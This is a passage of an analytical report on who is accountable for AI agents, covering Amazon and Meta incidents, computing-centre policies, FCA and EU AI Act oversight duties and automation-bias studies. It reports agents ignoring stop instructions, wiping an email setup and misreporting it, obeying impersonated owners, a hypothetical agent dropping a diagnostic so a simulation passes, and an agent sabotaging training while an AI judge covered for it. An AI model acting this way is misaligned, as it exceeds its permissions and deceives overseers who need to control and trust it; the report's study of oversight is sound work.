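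Managers bear the most responsibility under this test, because they decide how many people have to agree and how quickly staff should adopt the tools. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. One senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable." If engineers had raised that concern, whoever heard it would share responsibility for the error, but the newspaper did not report that any engineers had.

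The same argument has arisen over a consumer product. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) summarises a Reuters report about staff testing Muse, Meta's personal agent. Muse reminded one of them to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and she wrote that she had "definitely" not given it access to other apps. A colleague found that his Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default. Meta's spokesperson said that Android users must opt in. Whoever is right, a permission that people don't remember giving is poor evidence that they accepted the risk.

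Neither Meta nor Amazon has said publicly what was monitoring the agent, who received an alert, who could have stopped the agent or who allowed work to resume. Both companies investigated their own incidents, Meta through its incident report and Amazon through its standing review process, called Correction of Error.

### Narrower access for the agent

The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own account, with only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. An agent sent to repair Cost Explorer might have permission to change settings but not to delete the environment. ComplexDiscovery reports that agents routinely log in with fixed keys that give broad, lasting access, when they could use temporary keys tied to a task.

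Limiting an agent's permissions takes time at the start, when someone has to work out what the task requires, and again whenever the agent hits a limit and waits for a person to extend it. Engineers in a hurry will be tempted to request every permission at once. Standard sets of permissions for common jobs reduce the time needed, and the service owner is the natural person to write them.

Narrower access would probably have prevented the December outage if the deletion happened as the newspaper's sources described. At Meta, it would have helped only if it had limited what the agent could do on the forum. The agent didn't need access to the sensitive data, because an employee with enough authority made the change. If the agent had been able to read the forum but not post there, its draft would have gone back to the engineer.

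### A second person's approval

A second person can catch what the first one missed, but a sign-off rule has to cover the right changes. The one described in Treadwell's note applied to "AI-assisted" changes, and it is unclear whether that includes a change an engineer makes by hand after reading an agent's advice, as happened at Meta and in the wiki case. AWS's rule seems better designed because it depends on access to live systems, regardless of whose idea the change was. It also gives nobody a reason to hide that an agent helped.

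Reviewing agents' changes can take a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose a department has 40 engineers, 8 of them senior, and each engineer's agents make five changes a day to live systems. If the senior engineers must approve the changes made by the other 32 engineers' agents, they have 160 to review a day. At 10 minutes each, that takes every senior engineer 3 hours and 20 minutes a day.

Waiting for a review may take longer than the review itself. If a reviewer takes an hour on average to get to a request, an agent that needs six approvals in sequence waits six hours during a job that might otherwise take minutes. The reviewer can approve the whole plan at once, but the approval should lapse if the agent departs from it.

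Most of this work disappears if the rule covers only changes that are hard to undo or that alter who can see what. If one change in twenty qualifies, the senior engineers together get 8 requests a day, which take 80 minutes in total. Having fewer requests also helps keep approvals from becoming routine.

The approver must also understand the service. Most engineers would question a request to delete a live environment, but a mistake in a complicated access setting is much harder to spot, and a second person who knew no more than Meta's questioner might have approved it. For such changes, the approver should come from the team that owns the service or the data.

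Emergencies are the hard case because staff are most reluctant to wait for a colleague during a live fault. According to the Financial Times's source, the AWS engineers had let the agent resolve an issue by itself. A firm can let one person act alone in an emergency if someone else reviews the action the next day. It should count how often staff use this exception, because if they use it every week, it has become normal practice.

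### A named owner who can suspend the agent

Someone should also be able to suspend an agent without first finding out whose it is. Many firms would struggle to do this. ComplexDiscovery writes that most organisations have no inventory of the agents they run. It cites a Saviynt survey of 235 security chiefs, of whom only 5% were confident they could contain a compromised agent. Saviynt sells security products, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

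Having a named owner for an agent usually takes little effort, perhaps an entry in a register and a deputy for nights and holidays. A mistaken suspension is more disruptive because it stops everything that depends on the agent until the owner has investigated. A service that customers rely on therefore needs a way to keep running without its agent.

An agent's owner needs a way to suspend it that works without its cooperation, such as revoking its account, because the agent may ignore instructions to stop. Landymore recounts that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, let an experimental agent control her computer, and it nearly wiped out her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop.

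Suspending the agent would not have ended the data exposure at Meta. By the time the data was open, the agent had already posted its wrong answer, and someone had to reverse the employee's change. The power to do that belongs with the owner of the data. The agent's owner would still have had to take down the wrong answer and find out what else the agent had posted. Otherwise, another person might follow the answer, or another agent might repeat it, as happened with the outdated wiki at Amazon.

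## Agents on shared research machines

Universities and national laboratories have let strangers share large computers for decades, and they long ago settled who is responsible for a job. Case Western Reserve University's *Acceptable Use Policy for High Performance Computing (HPC) Cluster* is typical. It makes users "responsible for all activities conducted under their account," whether they type a command themselves or leave a script to run unattended.

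The rule works because centres also allow only one person per account. Staff at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee immediately disable an account if they find evidence that more than one person is using it. Under the *Account Policies* of NERSC, a US Department of Energy centre in California, a user who shares one login loses all their logins. Staff can therefore trace a log entry to a person, which the shared credential at OpenAI prevented.

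This rule is awkward to apply to an AI agent. The agent usually runs under its owner's account, so the log still identifies one person, but that person may not have typed, read or even wanted the command.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 experiment that showed how much an agent's actions can differ from what its owner wants. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had an email account, access to the group chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) that ran around the clock. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite the files that held their own instructions.

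An agent's owner was the person who had set it up, had administrative control over where it ran, and could change or withdraw its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner, whatever name they gave. An owner in this sense is close to what a computing centre calls an account holder.

One non-owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested wiping its whole email setup. It asked her to confirm before going ahead, when it should have asked its owner. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but it had deleted only its own connection to the mailbox. The owner could still see the email on the provider's website, and he had to reinstall the connection by hand.

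In another test, a non-owner told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and always add a question. They continued for at least nine days and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. Flux also set up a recurring job to check for new messages, with no end date. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but exchanges like this can go on for days before an owner steps in.

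The idea for that test came from an accident in which an owner saw agents replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down. The owner had full control of the agent but had not realized that a user was prompting the agents every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for the wiped email. They list the non-owner who asked, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands, and the company that trained the model. They conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs," and that three foundations are missing:

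- a grounded stakeholder model, meaning a reliable representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is dealing with, whom its actions may affect and what it owes each of them
- verifiable identity, so that an agent can establish who someone is
- reliable authentication, so that it can check that an instruction really came from that person

In one case, a researcher adopted an owner's display name and contacted his agent in a new private channel. The agent accepted her as the owner, though it had detected the same trick in a channel where it already knew her. Better software could fix some of this, but Shapira and colleagues think part of the problem comes from language models themselves. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell an order from a message it is only supposed to read.

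The conclusion about attribution is somewhat too strong. Every agent had an owner, and the researchers always knew who it was. They could not settle who was at fault, but the account-holder rule does not depend on fault. The rule makes accountability clear, but Ash's owner would be responsible for the wiped email setup even though another person requested it, he did not see it, and the agent misreported it.

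Enforcement seems to depend on the owner being there. A researcher spent over an hour extracting promises from Ash to leave the chat server, and one message from the owner reversed them. The study doesn't show how often an owner would need to step in, because the team looked for single examples of failure and did not measure rates. The agents also refused some requests, such as forging an email sender's address or altering stored emails.

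### A failed simulation and its quickest fix

Each agent in that experiment had a machine to itself. The stakes are higher on a supercomputer, because an agent there uses a project's computing time and produces results that other scientists may rely on. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a hypothetical agent assigned to rescue a failed set of physics simulations. The agent can read the error reports, change the settings and resubmit the runs.

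Suppose the simulation is of gas in a sealed box. No energy enters or leaves, so the total should stay the same, and a check called a conservation diagnostic stops the run if the total drifts by more than 0.1%. The run stops with 3% too much energy, which means that something is wrong with the model or the numerical method. The agent could look for the fault, which might take days. It could also get the job to finish in one of three quicker ways:

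- It could add numerical damping, a kind of artificial friction that smooths out the instability.
- It could loosen the convergence tolerance, which sets how exact each step of the calculation must be.
- It could drop the diagnostic.

Any of these might satisfy the instruction to rescue the run, and all of them could hide the evidence that the physics was wrong.

A scientist could take the same shortcuts, but DeBardeleben argues that the scientist and the agent differ before the choice is made. The scientist knows that they may lose their access or reputation for loosening a check, and this influences the decision even though institutions often respond late or badly. The agent has no career to protect. If its shortcut is discovered, people investigate, change the model or restrict its tools, and the consequences fall on those people and their institution. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch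 "accountability asymmetry."

He accepts that better foresight would make agents safer in many ordinary cases, but not that it could replace outside controls. An agent may correctly predict that a looser tolerance will hide the problem and choose it anyway, if the set-up offers a strong enough reward for finishing. Giving agents something to lose could make matters worse, because an agent with a stake in its own future might conceal defects or resist shutdown. He doesn't claim that people are reliable, or that the argument depends on whether AI systems are conscious.

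The argument is weaker where it assumes that consequences make scientists more careful. They can also encourage shortcuts, since a researcher with a deadline may gain more from a finished run than they fear from a dropped check. An agent has no paper to publish, but instructions that reward completion can create similar pressure. DeBardeleben gives no evidence about whether people or agents take such shortcuts more often, and his example is hypothetical. He is still right that nobody can rely on the threat of consequences to restrain an agent, so anyone who used to depend on that threat needs another safeguard.

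Another difference, less related to deterrence, is that an agent may drop a diagnostic without any person knowing, whereas a scientist who drops one at least knows about it. The agent might mention the change in its report, but the report could be wrong, as Ash's was about the deleted secret.

### Holding the owner to account instead

Although nobody punishes an autopilot, we hold its makers and operators accountable, and we can do the same with an agent's owner. DeBardeleben agrees and says his argument depends on this accountability. He objects, however, that deciding who is responsible after a failure does not by itself stop a bad run from going ahead.

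But the owner can also think ahead. A scientist who will have to answer for the agent has a reason to put the diagnostics out of its reach and to compare a finished run with others known to be sound. The threat of consequences then works indirectly, through the way the owner sets up the agent.

For this to work, the owner has to foresee the shortcut, be able to block it, and have some chance of detecting it if it happens anyway. The shortcut is hard to foresee because there are many ways to make a failing simulation finish. It is hard to block if the agent runs with all the owner's permissions, since the agent can then edit whatever the owner can. It is hard to detect because a run without its diagnostic looks like a success.

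Checking every change could take the owner as long as doing the rescue by hand. If the agent must ask before changing tolerances or diagnostics, the owner has to read only those requests. Some shortcuts, such as extra damping, will still get through unless the owner thought to require approval for them too.

DeBardeleben proposes separating the roles. One process drafts a change, a critic reviews it alongside the diagnostic evidence, sensitive changes wait for further approval, and the program that carries out changes can reach only a test queue. Later, an auditor looks for a pattern across many changes. The audit matters because three changes that each double a tolerance may look modest but together make it eight times looser.

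This is separation of duties again, and two AI models may still fail in the same way. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. He therefore wants reviewers with different information or a different task.

The reply is right about who should be accountable, but that accountability protects the simulation only if the owner can limit and inspect the agent in practice. Much of that depends on what the computing centre allows and provides.

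### What three computing centres require

Computing centres have begun to include agents in their rules, and most start from the existing rule that users are responsible for what they do on the system. At Purdue University in Indiana, RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* holds users accountable for what an agent does "exactly as if you had typed it yourself." The Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) in Wisconsin warns users that "The agent did it" is no excuse.

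This principle works differently at NERSC, the University of Arizona and LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that researchers across Europe use. The table draws on NERSC's guidance on coding agents and its account rules, the University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, and LUMI's *AI agent guide*.

| | NERSC | University of Arizona | LUMI |
|---|---|---|---|
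| User | Answers for every prompt, command, file change and network connection, and verifies the results | Approves consequential commands, sets limits where possible and helps to investigate incidents | Watches the agent, checks its job settings and avoids running more than one |
| Centre's staff | Vet users, disable shared accounts and decide whether to restore them | May stop an agent before they know what the user intended, then contact the user when practical | May stop disruptive processes |
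| Project leader | Approves and removes project members, and explains any account sharing in writing | No duty in the agent policy | No duty in the agent guide |

The centres disagree most about how much an agent may do unsupervised. Arizona prohibits any workflow in which an agent keeps acting towards a goal without a person approving each action. Its examples include resubmitting jobs based on earlier results and changing the computational strategy before trying again, which is almost exactly what DeBardeleben's rescue agent does. Instructing the agent to be careful does not count as oversight.

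NERSC gives agents more freedom. It recommends a mode in which the agent can read whatever the user can but can change files only inside one working directory. It reserves full autonomy for isolated environments such as containers. A rescue agent could therefore do much of its work at NERSC, provided the user verified the outcome. But a simulation's settings and diagnostics are likely to be in that same working directory, so the restriction would protect other people's files from the agent but not the files that the user's own science depends on.

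Requiring approval for every action leads to what NERSC calls "approval fatigue." Arizona's rule seems most useful for submitting jobs, which happens less often than editing files and uses time on a shared machine. For small edits, NERSC's boundary is probably the better safeguard.

*Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, tells users not to let an agent run commands automatically on shared systems and to review every job script. It also says users should contact the help desk before an agent runs a large experiment, so that staff are involved before anything goes wrong.

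LUMI has also extended the ban on sharing accounts to cover AI agents. Users may run an agent on their own workstation, but giving account access to one on a system they do not control, such as an online chatbot, counts as sharing credentials. The rule formally keeps each account under one person's control. But an agent that takes instructions from anyone who emails it, as Ash did, is in effect a shared account wherever it runs. LUMI advises caution about hidden instructions in web pages and documents, but it doesn't treat an agent following them as a breach of the rule.

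### What staff and project leaders can see

Staff at a computing centre are well placed to notice an agent that disrupts other people. OLCF reserves the right to monitor all activity on its machines, and Purdue RCAC may stop a disruptive agent without notice. Staff can also build in protection, so that thousands of users don't each have to design their own limits. According to USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, the University of Southern California's computing centre offers agents with an added safety layer because one wrong command could delete the wrong directory or slow a login node for hundreds of people.

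None of this would catch the dropped diagnostic. The rescued run uses its normal share of the machine and finishes cleanly, so it looks like any other job to the staff. Only someone who knows the physics can judge whether a missing check matters. If the user has not noticed, that person is usually the project leader.

Centres have traditionally given project leaders real duties. OLCF requires the leader to sign its *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) before it processes any account for the project. A NERSC form from 2012 made leaders responsible for ensuring that users met their obligations. ACCESS, a US programme that gives researchers time on computers at many sites, allows project leaders to suspend a user's access under its *Acceptable Use Policy*.

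Yet the agent rules of the three centres in the table give the project leader no new duties. Harvard's research computing group, FASRC, does better on one point, telling users who are in doubt to consult the project leader before running an agent on restricted data. A similar rule for scientific checks would be easy to write. The leader would list the diagnostics and tolerances that no agent may change, and users would have to ask for any exception.

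The rules also give little guidance on restarting a stopped agent. Arizona says that after stopping an agent, staff will try to contact the user to find the cause and agree on corrective action, but it does not say who decides whether the agent may run again. Unless staff restrict the account, the user could presumably restart it the same day.

NERSC's rule on shared accounts is a better model. The project leader or an authorised project manager must explain in writing why the sharing happened and give an assurance that it will not happen again. NERSC then decides whether to restore the user's access. If the same procedure applied to an agent that staff had stopped, the person who most wants the job finished would not decide whether to restart it. The project leader would also learn that the agent existed, which they might never do under the current rules.

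## Named owners and human overseers in UK finance and EU law

A computing centre enforces its rules on agents mainly by closing accounts. Financial firms in the UK, and organisations in the European Union that use AI for sensitive purposes, answer to regulators who can also fine them. UK regulation makes a named senior manager accountable for an agent, whereas the EU's AI Act requires the organisation to appoint people to oversee it.

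### The FCA's examples

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how UK banks, insurers and other financial firms treat their customers. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its talks with industry and its programmes for testing firms' AI tools. The examples create no new requirements, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They cover tools that a firm builds, buys, receives inside another product or gives to staff to support decisions. Each firm has to work out what is proportionate for its own use.

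Many firms already have agents that the examples could apply to. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Most of those agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The figure covers only the firms that took part, and firms with agents may have been more willing to answer.

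According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA encourages firms to keep an inventory of their agents so that they can monitor and manage them. To be useful in an incident, an entry needs to list at least the agent's owner, the systems and data it can reach, and the controls on it. An insurer's entry might read: "amends policies; owner, head of policy administration; reads the record of the customer who made the request; cannot make payments; compliance may suspend." Someone should regularly compare the entry with what the agent's account can actually do, so that if the account can read every customer's record, the firm finds the mismatch before an incident occurs.

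Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that, when risks emerged, staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Others had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI, so their records lacked the detail needed for an audit. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), some firms also failed to adapt their monitoring when their systems changed. One firm did better by having an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before deployment.

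The FCA is also sceptical of human review as a general remedy. Lewis Silkin reports its warning that firms can rely on manual checks, feel reassured and leave the underlying fault in place. Oversight counts as meaningful when the reviewer challenges the system, has defined triggers for escalation and is trained well enough to recognise a problem. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), if people keep having to step in, the firm should ask whether to change the model or how it is used. This is good advice, because frequent interventions can make oversight look effective when they also suggest that the agent is not working properly.

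### Senior managers and reasonable steps

The examples matter because the FCA can already act against individual managers. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018, regulators approve the people who run a firm, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the manager in charge of that area, but it has to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach.

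A senior manager therefore isn't automatically liable for every mistake an agent makes. Liability depends on what they did beforehand and how they responded. Mondaq reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage. They don't need to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge the people who are. The board sets the overall strategy and decides how much risk to accept. Compliance, risk and internal audit staff need the expertise to question a deployment and the authority to intervene.

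The FCA applied this to agents more directly on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls would manage the risks in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The FCA's sanctions for breaking existing rules include fines, public censure, prosecution and bans from regulated work. A firm remains responsible for an agent it buys from a supplier, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms must also prepare to deal with customers' own agents, and establish what each customer has allowed their agent to do.

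It is debatable whether a regime written for human decisions suits AI agents. In the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), a summary of replies to a discussion paper, respondents said that existing governance structures, including this regime, were sufficient for AI's risks. They replied before firms had agents that act over many steps, and a firm that would have to comply with new rules has a reason to call the old ones sufficient. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030, was published in July 2026. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expected the regime to stay as it was, with some clarification for autonomous AI.

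The regime works best when an agent stays within one manager's area. An agent that amends insurance policies may use the head of operations' database and the chief actuary's pricing rules to do work for the head of policy administration. All three could take reasonable steps in their own areas without any of them checking what the agent does across all three. A firm can avoid this by naming one senior manager in the inventory as accountable for each agent, whichever systems it uses.

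### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their use. One listed use is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life or health insurance. The duties are split between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer.

Article 14 concerns the provider's design. Where appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

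- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect anomalies in its operation
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure

The safe-state condition matters for an agent that changes records. If someone stops the agent after it cancels a customer's old life cover but before it starts the new cover, the customer has no insurance. The provider would need to make the two changes a single step, or have the stop reverse the cancellation.

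Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for using the system, monitor its operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

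A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law counts as having met the duty to monitor, and it keeps the logs with its other regulatory records. It still has to assign human overseers.

The staff on call at OpenAI in June seem to have lacked the authority that the Act requires overseers to have, since they could only advise on whether a test should continue. But the Act penalises the organisation. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Act has no equivalent of the UK senior manager's personal duty. An EU firm could therefore appoint a well-trained overseer without making clear which executive is responsible for the result. A UK firm could have the opposite problem, with a named executive but no clear statement of who monitors the system.

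These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including insurance, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law covers. Systems already in service when the duties begin will be subject to most of them only if their design changes significantly, which gives firms a reason to deploy early and change little.

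### An insurer's agent that opens too many records

Suppose an insurance group sells life cover in the UK and, through an Irish subsidiary, in the EU. Both companies use the same AI agent, which the group bought as a general office assistant, to amend policies on a shared customer database. A customer in Dublin asks to raise her cover from €100,000 to €150,000. The agent calculates the new premium and drafts the change, and a member of staff approves it. The premium is correct, but to calculate it the agent also opened the records of 60 other customers of about her age, including their medical notes. Its account had permission to open them.

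Articles 14 and 26 apply to the agent because it does pricing. If it only corrected addresses, they would not apply, although data-protection law would. The group has also turned an ordinary assistant into a high-risk system. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to whoever changes a system's purpose in this way, so the group can't assume that the supplier will provide the stop procedure or the information that overseers need.

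The member of staff who approved the amendment could not have noticed the problem, because the agent read the records before there was a draft to review. Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) lists the review's five levels of autonomy, named after the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. This agent works at the approver level, where the AI prepares the work and a person signs off the key steps. A second approver would not help, since both would see the same correct premium in the draft.

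Noticing the problem requires a monitor that compares each customer's request with the records the agent opens while handling it. A simple rule would raise an alert whenever the agent opens the record of someone who isn't on the policy. The alert should go to a trained overseer who can see the full log, not to the person waiting for the amendment.

Under Article 26, the Irish subsidiary's overseer needs the authority to act on that alert. Under the FCA's examples, the UK company has more freedom to choose who may suspend the agent, as long as the control functions can intervene. Because the two companies share one agent with one account, stopping it in Dublin also stops the work in London. The group should agree in advance that either company's overseer may stop the agent for both. Otherwise the Irish overseer may hesitate to disrupt a business they have no authority over.

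The group then has to decide what to report. Data-protection law in the UK and the EU gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, and lawyers could argue over whether opening medical notes unnecessarily 60 times qualifies. According to The Legal 500, the FCA has said that its reporting rules for major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. This case might have counted as a near miss if the monitor had blocked the agent before it opened the notes.

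| | UK company | Irish subsidiary, once the EU duties apply | Sensible arrangement for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice? | The firm, through monitoring that it can show is adequate | The overseers it has assigned, using the tools that Article 14 requires | A monitor on record access, with alerts to a trained overseer |
| Who may suspend? | Whoever the firm authorises, including control functions | The overseer; the company must suspend if it finds a risk as the Act defines it | Either company's overseer, for both companies |
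| Who may allow a restart? | Not specified, but the senior manager is accountable | Not specified | The head of policy administration and the head of compliance, jointly |
| What must be on record? | Enough to show reasonable steps and an auditable approval | The agent's logs and the incident reports | The inventory entry, the approval, the logs, the alert, the stop and the reasons for a restart |

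The UK column depends more on judgment, so the insurer's records matter more there. Suppose the head of policy administration approved an account that could read the whole database because narrowing its access would have taken a week. If she recorded the decision, her reason and the controls meant to compensate, the FCA could judge whether the decision was reasonable. Without a record, she would have to argue that she had considered the risk at all. TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), a law firm's advice to insurers, stresses that boards and senior managers stay personally accountable for consumer outcomes whether a person or a machine produced them.

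### Who may accept the remaining risk

After the group restricts the agent's account to records linked to an open request, it must decide whether the agent may run again. Some risk remains because the link may be wrong or a joint policy may expose a former spouse's records. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) call the person who makes this decision a responsibility anchor, someone with independent authority to accept or refuse the risk that remains after the checks.

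Wang and Liu, two computer scientists at the Harbin Institute of Technology, propose a theoretical framework for software changes, which nobody has yet tested in the field. In their example, an order system records an order as "cancelled" whether the customer withdrew it or the payment timed out. Agents can quickly add a separate "expired" status throughout the code. But someone must decide what happens when a payment arrives after the order has expired, and the people in charge of orders and of payments may each have to accept the decision. An agent can propose the change and supply evidence for it, but doing the work doesn't give it the authority to accept the risk.

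An organisation may have a single anchor or several whose joint acceptance it needs. The test is whether anyone can overrule a refusal. A table like the one for the coding agent in the first section isn't enough to tell, because it can list a department as consulted without showing whether its objection is final. Several approvals can also all come from people who report to one boss, who makes the real decision. But a compliance officer whose consent nobody can normally waive is an anchor, even if the officer signs only one form.

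At the insurer, the head of policy administration wants the agent back because requests are piling up. If she can overrule the head of compliance, she is the only anchor and compliance only advises her. The FCA expects control functions to be able to intervene, but that may mean only that they can stop an agent, not that they can keep it stopped. Article 26 has a similar gap, since it sets out when the deployer must suspend use but not who may resume it.

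For an agent that handles medical notes, requiring both managers to agree seems right. The insurer's data protection officer would be a poor third approver, because the law makes that role advisory and independent. An officer who decided whether the processing could go ahead would have to monitor their own decision.

If nobody can override an anchor's refusal, the insurer's staff must do the agent's work. If the agent handles 200 requests a day and a person needs 15 minutes for each, that takes 50 hours a day, or nearly seven full-time staff. A firm without that capacity will press the anchors to accept, whatever their formal authority. The FCA wants firms to maintain fallback options for resilience, and those options also make it possible for an anchor to refuse.

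### Overseers who approve by habit

The main objection to both sets of rules is that the people they name may approve whatever the AI proposes. One person signing off all 200 amendments in a seven-and-a-half-hour day would have two and a quarter minutes for each. Most would be correct, so approving them unread would rarely cause visible trouble.

Experiments in medicine support the objection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice throughout. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and they could ignore it. They scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group with sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference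 was 14 percentage points.

All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial did not compare them with untrained doctors, so the training may have helped, but it did not make them immune to errors in the AI's output. The trial was also small. Half of the cases contained errors, far more than an insurer would tolerate from an agent. People tend to miss rare errors more often than common ones, so the result is probably optimistic.

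Experience only partly helps people catch an AI system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group assessed about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were about 82% and 46%. An insurer that assigned its most experienced staff to oversight could expect them to do better than novices but still miss many errors.

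Other studies have not found that people defer more to machines than to other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 participants, including civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This weakens the claim that people trust software too much simply because it is software. The result is less reassuring about oversight, because the experiments measured whose advice people followed, not whether they caught bad advice. An overseer who trusts an agent no more than a competent colleague may still approve its mistakes.

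Article 14 names automation bias but only requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. The doctors' results suggest that awareness is a weak safeguard. Article 26 also requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time, but the article doesn't specify how much. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The FCA addresses the problem more directly by criticising box-ticking and telling firms to fix a system that needs constant correction, but its examples don't set a standard for how many errors a reviewer should catch.

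A firm can set its own standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. Reid and colleagues' idea of mixing known-bad outputs into the review queue works even with small numbers. Suppose the insurer plants 20 wrong amendments a month among the 4,000 that an overseer reviews, and expects the overseer to catch at least 15. Someone who catches 90% of errors would fall short by chance in about 1% of months, and someone who catches only half would pass in about 2%. One month is therefore enough to tell a careful overseer from an inattentive one, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones and a reliable process removes any that the overseer approves.

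If the overseer fails, the workload may be the cause. In that case, the cap Reid and colleagues propose on each reviewer's load would help, provided that the manager who wants the requests cleared does not set it.

Neither the FCA's examples nor Article 26 calls for an outsider to test a deployer's overseers, though some US states require outside audits of AI developers. The insurer's internal auditors could run the test and report the results to the board. Under the UK regime, the results would be good evidence that a senior manager had taken reasonable steps if the manager acted on them, but damaging evidence if the manager learned that overseers were missing half of the errors and changed nothing. A cautious manager might therefore prefer not to test, unless the FCA makes clear that it also regards the absence of any test as a failure.

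## Outside assessors inside the laboratories

An insurer's auditors can test its overseers, but they still work for the insurer. The AI laboratories have begun to try more independent embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. In March 2026 the non-profit METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitors and had exposed several new weaknesses. Such assessments were occasional until the Hugging Face breach led to a public promise of them, and companies and assessors were still arguing over the terms in November.

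### Six days with the July transcripts

After the breach, OpenAI let three outsiders onto its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but it invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

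The extra visits mattered because of how OpenAI had chosen the evidence. The team began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds agents that attacked but may miss agents that used the message board for something else. The team noted this gap in its second draft, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had accessed the board. Without the overlap, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' chains of thought. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing in them.

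The team also checked whether the set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they could read a little over 90% of it.

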